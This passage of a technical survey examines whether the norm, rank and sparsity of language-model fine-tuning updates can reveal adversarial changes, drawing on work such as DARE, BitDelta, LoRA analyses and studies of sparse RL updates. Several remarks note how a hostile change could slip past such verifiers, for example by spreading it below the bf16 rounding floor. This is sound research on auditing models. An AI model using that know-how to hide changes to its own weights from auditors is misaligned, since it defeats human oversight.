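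The distance grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power close to 0.5, as the random-sign calculation predicts. If the steps had all pointed in the same direction, the power would be 1. The fit compares different tasks, so the data changed along with the number of steps. Using only the smallest and largest angles gives a power of about 0.65, although the smallest is heavily rounded. Even so, the steps seem to have largely cancelled out.

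*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, in a language model with 30 million parameters, the distance between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pre-training. This makes it harder to treat a small update as a sign of good pre-training. *SPDF* (2023) found that a larger GPT model moved less than a smaller one when both learned to turn structured data into text, and favours better pre-training as the explanation. A lower learning rate for the larger model would have the same effect.

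The small size of the updates may also reflect the training method more than the task. Radiya-Dixit and Wang also trained BERT on the same tasks by learning which weights to set to zero and leaving the others unchanged. On the task with the most training steps, this method set 12.9% of the weights to zero and reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. If those weights were of typical size, the relative norm of the update was about $\sqrt{0.129}$, or 0.36, roughly four times the largest value estimated for ordinary fine-tuning.

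### What compression says about size

In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed individual weights by less than 0.002. Their method, DARE, resets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the average effect on each layer's output the same. They could discard 90% of the changes with little loss of performance. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked well after losing 99%, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

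DARE increases the norm of the update, so its results don't show that the update was ten or a hundred times larger than it needed to be. Discarding 90% of the changes and multiplying the rest by 10 makes the expected squared norm ten times larger, so the norm grows by a factor of about 3.2. Discarding 99% and multiplying the rest by 100 increases the norm by a factor of about 10. Without this rescaling, discarding even 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably hurt performance.

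In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded only whether every weight had gone up or down, plus one number per matrix for the size of all its changes. They set this number to the average size, then adjusted it so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the uncompressed model. They tested this on 17 models with up to 70 billion parameters and reported little loss in performance overall, though the losses were larger on some tests. For example, Llama 2-7B Chat solved 22.7% of a set of school mathematics problems before compression, 18.3% with the average sizes and 20.2% after adjustment.

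If the changes in a matrix follow a normal distribution, replacing the size of each change with the average introduces an error of about 60% of the update's norm. Two updates can therefore be far apart in the Frobenius norm and still produce models that perform similarly. The overall scale matters much more than the individual sizes. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that performance fell steeply when the shared size in BitDelta moved even slightly from the average.

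Compression is thus good evidence that updates are redundant, meaning that many different updates would have the same effect, but weaker evidence that they are small. How much an update can be compressed also depends on the choice of base model. Yu and colleagues compared one coding model with two possible bases. Relative to Code Llama, which its developers had fine-tuned to make it, most weights had changed by less than 0.0002. Relative to Llama 2, which Code Llama was itself built from, many had changed by more than 0.01, because Code Llama had trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related text. Discarding 10% of the changes relative to Llama 2 cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

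### Measurements on newer open models

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares open base models with the instruction-following versions that their developers released. For each model, Wang averaged the relative norms of the changes to its weight matrices. The table lists these averages, along with those for models that went through continued pre-training.

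| Model | Training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Base to instruct | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base to instruct | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base to instruct | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base to instruct | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Base to instruct | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Base to instruct | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base to instruct | 0.110 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Base to instruct | 0.140 |
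| Llama-3.2-1B | Base to instruct | 0.156 |
| Gemma-1-2B | Base to instruct | 0.610 |
| Four Qwen2.5 coding and mathematics models | Continued pre-training | 0.305 to 0.831 |

The individual values are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang gives 0.016 instead of 0.006 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.122 instead of 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. But the differences between models are much larger than these discrepancies. The change in Gemma-1-2B was about 100 times the lower figure for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and both were official releases by well-known developers. Many ordinary updates can therefore fairly be called small, but not all of them.

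The cause of this spread is uncertain because Wang compared finished models without controlling for how developers trained them. Wang suggests that the large changes in the Llama-3.2 models may be due to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. However, Wang warns that differences in architecture and data could be responsible.

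More direct comparisons, however, suggest that reinforcement learning tends to change the weights less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used both methods on two models, with the same amount of data and number of steps, and found substantially smaller changes from reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect of the method also requires matching learning rates. The results for Qwen3-14B in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) were less clear. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly smaller total change than supervised training on answers without written-out reasoning, and about the same total change as supervised training on answers with it.

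These studies measure the difference between the old and new weights. Comparing the norms of the two full matrices would not work, because the norm can stay almost the same while the weights change. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both left the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, so the Frobenius norms must have stayed almost the same too. However, the leading singular directions rotated by 25 to 30 degrees, and the rest rotated further. The rotations were nearly identical for the two methods, whereas *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found much larger rotations after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

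### The linearised account

If an update is small enough, one can predict its effect without running the new model. The method is the same as using the slope of a curve to estimate its height a short distance away. For one output $f$ of the network,

$$f(x; W_0 + \Delta W) \approx f(x; W_0) + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f(x; W_0)}{\partial W_{ij}}\, \Delta W_{ij} .$$

Each derivative measures how sensitive the output is to one weight before fine-tuning. The formula omits curvature, so for small updates its error grows roughly with the square of the update's norm.

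This approximation makes fine-tuning much easier to analyse because the derivatives stay fixed throughout training. How much training on one example changes the output for another then depends on how closely their lists of derivatives align. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives a similarity score called the neural tangent kernel. These scores can be computed before training starts, and training becomes a form of regression that uses them.

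Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, asked how closely real fine-tuning follows this account. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters, with strength $\lambda$, and proved that after training time $t$

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2LE\, \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda} .$$

$\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $L$ limits how fast the outputs change with them, and $E$ is the model's error on the task before training. With the penalty, the bound levels off at $2LE/\lambda$ instead of growing in proportion to $t$. The proof assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. Under those assumptions, a model that already does well on the task has smaller gradients, so its parameters change less, but Adam largely removes this effect.

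Their experiments used AdamW to train LoRA on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Without the penalty, the trained parameters moved 2.52 from their starting values and accuracy was 91.6%. With a penalty of strength 10, they moved 0.34 and accuracy was 91.2%. This shows that the same task can be learned with very different amounts of movement, although these distances are for the parameters LoRA trains, not for the resulting change in the weight matrix.

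Staying closer to the pretrained model did not always make the linear approximation more accurate. The gap between the real model's outputs and those of the linear version was 2.79 with no penalty, 3.40 with a weak penalty of 0.1, and 2.30 with a penalty of 10. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also acknowledge earlier results in which fine-tuning did not behave linearly, so the approximation is best checked in each case.

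The approximation that omits curvature is most likely to fail when the learning rate is high or the run is long. With random signs, a learning rate ten times higher or a run one hundred times longer makes the update ten times larger and the omitted curvature about a hundred times more important. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and with the base weights from the worked example, the relative norm would take 3,600 steps to reach 0.3, about the smallest value that Wang found after continued pre-training.

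Wang also looked for signs of such a break by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights in gradually varying proportions and measuring how well the resulting models predicted text. Four instruction-tuned models predicted well throughout. For two models with continued pre-training, the prediction error rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 800 or more. Llama-3.2-1B, whose relative norm was 0.156, was in between, with a rise of about 2.7 nats. This doesn't test the first-order formula directly, but such large rises are hard to reconcile with a model that is nearly linear between the two sets of weights.

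### What the norm measures

The norm of an update mainly reflects the amount of training, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the scaling, and is a poor measure of how much the model learned. Penalizing distance from the starting weights reduced RoBERTa's movement by a factor of more than seven with almost no loss of accuracy, and DARE can increase an update's norm tenfold while leaving a large model's performance nearly intact.

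The data still has some effect on the norm, because it determines how often the steps agree in sign. With fixed settings, the norm after 1,000 steps could be about 32 times larger if all the steps agreed than if their signs were random. Any difference in norm between benign and adversarial training has to come from how often the steps agree or from attackers choosing different settings. The norm alone is not enough to tell which, because a relative norm of 0.016 could come from 1,000 steps with random signs or from about 32 steps that all agreed.

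## Whether the change has low rank

Doubling an update doubles its norm but leaves its rank unchanged, so rank could provide information that the norm lacks. Researchers often call fine-tuning low-rank, which can mean that some low-rank update would be good enough for the task, that training restricted to low rank can find such an update, or that full fine-tuning produces one without any restriction. A verifier can treat high rank as suspicious only if the third claim is true, but by most measures full fine-tuning does not produce low-rank updates.

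### The rank of a gradient

The argument for low rank starts with the gradient. Suppose a batch of training text contains $n$ tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. For token $i$, a layer receives the input $x_i$, and the list $g_i$ records how sensitive the training error is to each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, x_i^{\top} .$$

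Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, derive this form for a broad class of training objectives. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, which has rank one, so the sum has rank at most $n$. For example, a 20-token sentence gives a gradient of rank at most 20, even for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

Most training batches are too large for this limit to matter. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) used up to 8,192 tokens per step, while the matrices in one of its two models had a maximum rank of 896.

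Similarity between tokens can still concentrate the gradient in a few directions. If every input were a multiple of the same list $x$, the sum would reduce to one column times one row, with rank one for any number of tokens. When the inputs are less similar, the exact rank can be high even though a few directions hold most of the squared norm. *DiaBlo* (2025) reports that in one layer of Llama3-8B fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, a small share of the directions held 95% of the squared norm, both for the layer's inputs and for the sensitivities of its outputs. This suggests that the gradient is concentrated too, although the check covers only one layer and one dataset.

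### From one step to a whole run

The final update is a sum of many gradients, and the rank of a sum can be as large as the sum of the ranks. If each step's gradient has rank 10, then 410 steps can give the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix full rank if the directions keep changing, but the rank stays at 10 if they never change.

Adam can also raise the rank within a single step. At the first step it moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. For example:

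$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -3 \\ 3 & 1 & -1 \\ 5 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\operatorname{sign}(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank two, because its third row is twice the second minus the first, while the right matrix has rank three. If the same pattern continues to 4,096 rows and columns, replacing each entry with its sign raises the exact rank from 2 to 4,096.

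The effect on other measures is much smaller. In the large version, the stable rank rises only from about 2 to about 2.5, and four directions still hold 90% of the squared norm. This is a constructed example rather than a real gradient, but it shows how Adam can produce a full-rank update that is still highly concentrated in a few directions.

### Where the belief came from

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) argued that gradient descent makes most of its progress within a small part of the space of possible weight changes. If so, the steps of a training run would repeatedly follow the same few directions.

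A related idea is intrinsic dimension, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. Instead of training all the weights $\theta$, one trains a short list $z$ of $d$ numbers and uses a fixed random matrix $P$ to spread their effect over the whole model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z .$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that gives good performance, usually 90% of what full training reaches. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) recounts how this measure led to LoRA. Aghajanyan and colleagues used it to argue that fine-tuning a pre-trained language model needs few trained parameters, and that the fine-tuning update has low "intrinsic rank". Hu and colleagues then hypothesised that LoRA works because low-rank solutions exist.

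But a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank update, because it measures how many parameters have to be trained, not the rank of the resulting matrix. With $d = 1$, for example, the update to each weight matrix is a multiple of one fixed random matrix, which almost certainly has full rank. Every nonzero matrix in a small subspace of weight changes can also have full rank.

Some fine-tuning methods train few parameters but produce updates of high rank. *HyperAdapt* (2025) describes one that trains $n + m$ numbers for a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, as many as LoRA trains at $r = 1$. A LoRA update of that size has rank one, while most of the HyperAdapt updates had close to full rank, except in two of the attention matrices. *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) compares several parameter-efficient methods by their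 entropy-based effective rank. On Llama 3.1, the average was 16.8 for LoRA and 970.6 for KRAdapter, the method the paper proposes, out of a maximum of 1,024. A rank limit chosen for LoRA would therefore reject honest users of these high-rank methods.

### When a low-rank update is enough

For easy tasks, LoRA can find an update of very low rank that suffices. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA at rank one reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 94.2% and 94.4%.

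In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on harder material, programming questions and answers, and tested it on 164 programming problems. LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, while full fine-tuning solved 49.7%. After training on 20 billion tokens of plain code, LoRA solved only 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Mathematics needed less rank than code. After training on mathematics questions, LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.4%, close to the 64.2% from full fine-tuning.

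A shortfall like this doesn't prove that no good update exists at the lower rank, because training may have failed to find it. LoRA's usual scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, is one possible cause. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that this factor shrinks the gradients too much as $r$ grows, which slows learning so much that high ranks perform no better than very low ones. Biderman and colleagues increased $\alpha$ along with $r$, so the scaling factor is less likely to explain the gaps they found.

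### The rank of full fine-tuning updates

Biderman and colleagues also examined the updates from full fine-tuning on code. They saved the model at eight points between 0.25 billion and 20 billion tokens and counted how many directions made up 90% of each update's squared norm. Even at the earliest point, the count was 10 to 100 times the ranks people usually choose for LoRA, and it grew with further training. In one attention matrix, the base weights needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions, and the update's singular values fell off similarly.

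They acknowledged that they had measured only continued pre-training, and that instruction fine-tuning might give lower ranks. Later measurements suggest that its ranks are still far above LoRA's. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, and the 90% count averaged 54% of the maximum rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the entropy-based measure on RoBERTa, whose layers have a width of 768. Full fine-tuning on the sentence task consistently gave an effective rank above 400.

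Full fine-tuning can produce a low-rank update if the change is small enough. *Behemoth* (2026), which uses small models trained on synthetic data, reports that when a single fact was changed, fewer than 40 of 256 directions accounted for 95% of the update. The effect was clearest in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Training only some of the model's blocks lowered the count further, in some cases by a factor of ten.

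Hostile changes may not need higher rank than benign ones. An attacker who wants to alter one answer may produce a lower-rank update than an honest user who teaches the model a programming language.

### Comparing an update with noise

A figure such as 54% is hard to interpret without the figure for a matrix with no structure, so Altaf compared each update with random noise of the same shape. The table gives averages over the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the maximum rank. The scrambled-text update comes from training on Wikipedia articles whose words Altaf had shuffled.

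| Measure | Instruction update | Scrambled-text update | Base weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 81.6 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 92.8 |
| Directions for 90% | 54.1 | 44.0 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 | 43.6 |

If one counts singular values above 1% of the largest, the instruction update looks almost like noise. By stable rank it is 4.5 times lower. Even pure noise doesn't have a stable rank near the maximum, because some of its directions are stronger than others by chance. For a large random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the expected value is close to

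$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2} ,$$

which is a quarter of the maximum rank when the matrix is square.

The measures differ because the update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones. On average, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. The update is therefore more concentrated than noise, but it is not low-rank, because most of its squared norm is in the tail. Reports that reinforcement-learning updates have nearly full rank are also based on counting directions.

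Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The updates had stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Benign releases from one developer could differ widely. The update's average stable rank was 28.0% of the maximum for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 5.1% for that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A threshold on stable rank would have to allow for that range before it could be used to infer intent.

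### Different training data, similar rank

Altaf also tested whether the rank of an update depends on what the training teaches. Each comparison used the same model, optimiser settings and number of tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an average stable rank of 9.7% of the maximum after instruction training, 9.3% after training on Wikipedia and 9.4% after training on Python code. For SmolLM2-360M, the figures were 2.5%, 2.0% and 3.4%. Repeating the runs with new seeds and samples hardly changed the results, so the data did affect the rank in SmolLM2-360M, but instruction training fell between the other two.

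Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models. A model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs, so one might have expected an update closer to noise. Altaf tested whether the update mainly made common words more likely, but found similar signs of this in other runs and left the result unexplained.

A further experiment is closer to the problem of telling good training from bad. Altaf used direct preference optimisation to train a model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In a second run, Altaf swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. The stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%, and the updates had the same norm, so neither measure would have shown which model had learned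 the preferences.

This is evidence against using rank to judge an update's purpose, though Altaf didn't train any backdoors or remove any safety training. The work is also by a single independent researcher, was still under review in October 2026, and used one small model for the preference experiment.

Altaf's strongest evidence that an update's effect cannot be inferred from its rank is an experiment on the update that turned the Qwen3-0.6B base model into its instruction-following version. Altaf kept the singular values of the update to each attention and feed-forward matrix but replaced the directions with random ones. For these matrices, the real and scrambled updates therefore had exactly the same norm and the same rank by every measure based on singular values. Adding the scrambled update to the base model cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 5.8%, while the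 released instruction-following model scored 64.5% with its own chat prompt.

The rank of the whole weight matrix is even less informative than the rank of the update. The real update changed the entropy-based effective rank of the weights by 0.13%, and the scrambled one changed it by 0.48%.

Measuring rank can also fail to reveal that the wrong base model was used. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B model from the supervised fine-tuning stage had not been trained from the main release of the base model, although one would assume it had. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of zero. Their difference still had an average stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% found with the correct base. A verifier should therefore check the similarity of the two models before interpreting the rank of their difference.

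### Why LoRA updates have low rank

LoRA caps the rank at $r$ whatever the training data contains, because every column of $BA$ is a mixture of the $r$ columns of $B$. The first step in plain gradient descent shows what this does to the gradient. $B$ starts at zero, so if $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$, the update after one step is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A_0^{\top} A_0 ,$$

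where $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would have used. Multiplying by $A_0^{\top} A_0$ keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on $r$ randomly chosen input directions.

Those random directions can persist through training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several tasks and found that the final $A$ depended mainly on its starting value, while the final $B$ depended on the task. They also argue that a random, untrained $A$ should perform nearly as well as a trained one. A benign update and an adversarial one can therefore share many input directions.

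Raising $r$ doesn't necessarily raise the effective rank by much. Awofeso and colleagues found a narrow range of stable ranks in experiments on three language tasks, with the best learning rate chosen for each setting. Accuracy was good while the stable rank of the full weight matrix stayed close to the base model's. Accuracy fell once that stable rank passed a threshold, which varied with the task and the model. They suggest that LoRA works well because its training favours low-rank updates, even when the method allows higher ranks. For full fine-tuning, they measured the stable rank of the weights before and after training but not of the update itself, so their results don't show how much lower the stable rank of LoRA's updates is.

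Shuttleworth and colleagues compare the effective rank of LoRA and full fine-tuning updates, using the entropy-based measure. For LoRA at $r = 768$ on RoBERTa, the effective rank was consistently below 50 when $\alpha$ was 8, and appeared to stay above 100 when $\alpha$ was $2r$. Both figures are far below the 400 or more for full fine-tuning. LoRA's effective rank may be lower partly because multiplying $B$ by $A$ exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions.

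### New directions under LoRA

LoRA's effects are also visible in the complete weight matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular directions of the original. They call a direction an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. The LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, including Llama2-7B models trained at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, because full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing strong directions. A LoRA model with $r = 2{,}048$ resembled the fully fine-tuned one.

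The new directions affect behaviour. In one Llama2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size. This lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general text prediction. In RoBERTa models, shrinking original directions of similar strength made text prediction worse.

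A verifier could use intruder dimensions to help recognise LoRA, but not an attack, since the models that showed them came from ordinary training on code, mathematics and language tasks. The number of intruder dimensions also depends on the training settings and rises with the learning rate.

Repeated use of LoRA can also push the total update past a rank limit. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, using a new LoRA update for each and merging it into the weights before the next. Each task added its own intruders. Six updates of rank $r$ can add up to a total update of rank $6r$, so an honest user who trained at rank 8 could end up with an update of rank 48.

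### Merging and rounding

Rounding can hide LoRA's limit on the exact rank once someone merges the update into the base weights. A common format for the merged weights is bf16, which uses 16 bits and keeps 8 significant bits of each number. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.00006. Subtracting the base weights then gives

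$$\Delta W_{\text{recovered}} = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA + E ,$$

where $E$ contains the rounding errors, which follow no low-rank pattern.

In the earlier example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a rank-8 LoRA update has 0.9% of the matrix's norm. The update has eight nonzero singular values of about 0.26. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, they add 4,088 more, none larger than about 0.004. The table shows the calculated result.

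| Measure | Before merging | After merging in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 8 | 4,096 |
| Stable rank | 8 | 8.3 |
| Directions for 90% | 8 | 8 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 8 | about 1,500 |

Stable rank and the 90% count hardly change, because they use squared singular values and the squares of the rounding errors are tiny. The entropy-based measure uses the singular values themselves. The 4,088 small ones, which come from rounding, add up to about 7.4, compared with 2.1 for the eight large ones. An auditor who used this measure could mistake a genuine rank-8 update for one of very high rank.

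Altaf's measurements of released models show that rounding matters in practice, although they do not include merged LoRA updates. For each pair of models, Altaf simulated the rounding errors and counted how many of the update's singular values exceeded the largest that rounding alone could produce. For most pairs, at least 91% did. But preference training of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by only 0.4%, and just 13% of the update's singular values exceeded this rounding floor. In the reinforcement-learning stage that followed, 3% did.

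The same floor could help a verifier check a merged LoRA update. In the example, the floor is about 0.004, and counting only the singular values above it gives the correct rank of 8. However, this count would miss a deliberate change spread thinly enough over many directions to stay below the floor. The verifier could avoid the rounding problem by asking the fine-tuner for $B$ and $A$ separately, but would then need to check that the released model was built from them.

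## Whether the change is sparse

Shang and Chen also expect benign updates to be sparse when the training uses adapters. LoRA trains few parameters but changes nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, so its update is sparse only if one counts trained parameters rather than changed weights.

### Four meanings of "sparse"

Some authors call an update sparse because the method trains few parameters. At rank $r$, LoRA trains $r(d + k)$ numbers for a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Others mean that the update changes few of the network's modules, which are its separate matrices and layers. In the strict sense, an update is sparse if few entries change. A looser definition allows every entry to change, as long as a few hold most of the squared norm. For comparison, if the entries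 follow a normal distribution, the largest 1% hold about 8% of the squared norm, and it takes the largest 44% to reach 90%.

The table shows which of the first three meanings fits each method. The fourth depends on the particular update and has to be measured.

| Method | Few trained parameters? | Few existing modules touched? | Few existing weights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, after merging | Yes | The user chooses | No, nearly all in each adapted matrix |
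| Inserted adapter layers | Yes | Yes, at most the layer normalisation | Yes |
| Prefix tuning | Yes | Yes, none | Yes, none |
| Bias-only tuning | Yes | No, biases throughout the network | Yes, and none in the matrices |
| Training selected weights | Usually | Depends on the selection | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | No | No | Depends on the training settings and number format |

Inserted adapter layers and prefix tuning have a "yes" in the last column because they put the change in new parameters. Bias-only tuning adds no new parameters. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls bias-only tuning module-sparse because it trains one kind of parameter, and contrasts it with methods that select individual weights.

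### Training a chosen few weights

Song and colleagues found that in one layer of RoBERTa-Large, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of the gradient's entries accounted for 99% of its norm. The largest gradients were about a hundred times larger than those in the same model without pre-training. They conclude that fine-tuning only has to search a small part of the space of possible changes. Their method, SIFT, therefore updates only a small share of the weights, those with the largest gradients.

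A concentrated gradient does not always produce a concentrated update. In plain gradient descent, the first step is proportional to the gradient, so it is equally concentrated. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by the learning rate, so the largest 1% of the changes account for only about 1% of the squared norm. SIFT's update is sparse because SIFT trains only selected weights.

Sparse fine-tuning may not depend much on which weights are trained. In *S²FT*, Yang, Leng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples, training a random 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the weights. This gave a lower training loss than LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. Training 10% of the weights fitted the training data about as well as full fine-tuning. Random sparse training did better than both LoRA and full fine-tuning on harder mathematics and common-sense questions,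 but its results on easier mathematics fell as the share of trained weights shrank.

Graphics processors handle scattered weights slowly, so Yang and colleagues then trained whole attention heads and feed-forward channels, which form blocks of rows or columns in the weight matrices. They report that this beat LoRA by an average of 4.6% on common-sense questions and 1.3% on arithmetic.

The positions of the changed weights strongly affect the update's rank. Changing 41 of the 4,096 columns in a square matrix changes 1% of its entries and gives an update of rank at most 41. Scattering the same number of changes at random puts about 41 in each row, and the update then almost certainly has full or nearly full rank. An honest user could have good reasons to choose either method, so a verifier who expects sparse updates to have low rank would wrongly reject honest updates with scattered changes.

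### Few directions instead of few weights

*Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) uses "sparse" for an update that relies on few directions. Its method, Learned-Basis LoRA, starts with ordinary LoRA training and then finds an orthogonal basis for the column space of $B$, the space of output directions in which the update can act. Training continues with this basis fixed, so it can change only how the update uses those directions.

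They repeated the second stage with only two, four or eight directions per matrix. Across three mathematics tests, two models with 3 billion parameters each and two random seeds, two or four directions gave the best result in all 12 cases. On school mathematics problems, one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 32.4% before fine-tuning, 55.5% with two directions per matrix and 53.5% with eight. A larger LoRA without the restriction reached 61.3%, so two directions gave most of the improvement.

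Removing a single direction from the unrestricted LoRA cut its accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. A small share of the norm could matter too. When Sato and colleagues kept only the part of $B$ that lay along the learned directions, they kept 95.9% of its squared norm, yet accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.1%. A verifier who ignored the weakest 5% of an update could therefore miss something that affects behaviour.

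These experiments adapted only the last four layers, so the training was already sparse by module. Choosing directions across the whole model also required more of them. Qwen2.5-3B reached 44.1% accuracy with four directions in total and 55.3% with 32. Even one direction can change every entry in a matrix, so the results are evidence about how low the rank can be, but provide little evidence about how many weights have to change.

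### Unchanged weights after reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can produce a surprisingly sparse update. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference methods such as direct preference optimisation. In their main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

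The few weights that changed were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices, except that the layer-normalisation parameters hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank, with an average rank between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in four models. Even a sparse update can have full rank if its changes are scattered.

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 41.9% for one model and from 69.8% to 72.2% for the other. The retrained models matched the originals in 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights, although much of this agreement was guaranteed because the frozen weights did not change in either run.

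The share of weights counted as unchanged depends partly on how small a difference is ignored. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix also gives results for much smaller tolerances.

| Model after training | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
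| Eurus 7B, KTO version | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO version | 91.4% | 62.6% |

The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under the looser tolerance.

*The Path Not Taken* repeated the comparison on a partly different set of models with a stricter test, which in effect counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from long training runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which nearly two thirds of the weights changed, so the changed weights are not always "a small subnetwork".

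### How rounding hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues examined saved versions of one model during training and concluded that about 72% of its weights were never updated. But training can change a weight without changing its saved value, because bfloat16 has too few digits to record small changes.

For a weight between $2^{e}$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring bfloat16 values are $2^{e-7}$ apart. Near 0.02 the gap is $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, as in the merging example. Training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and round it to bfloat16 to run the model. The master copy accumulates every small step, but the rounded weight changes only when the accumulated movement exceeds half the gap, or about 0.00006.

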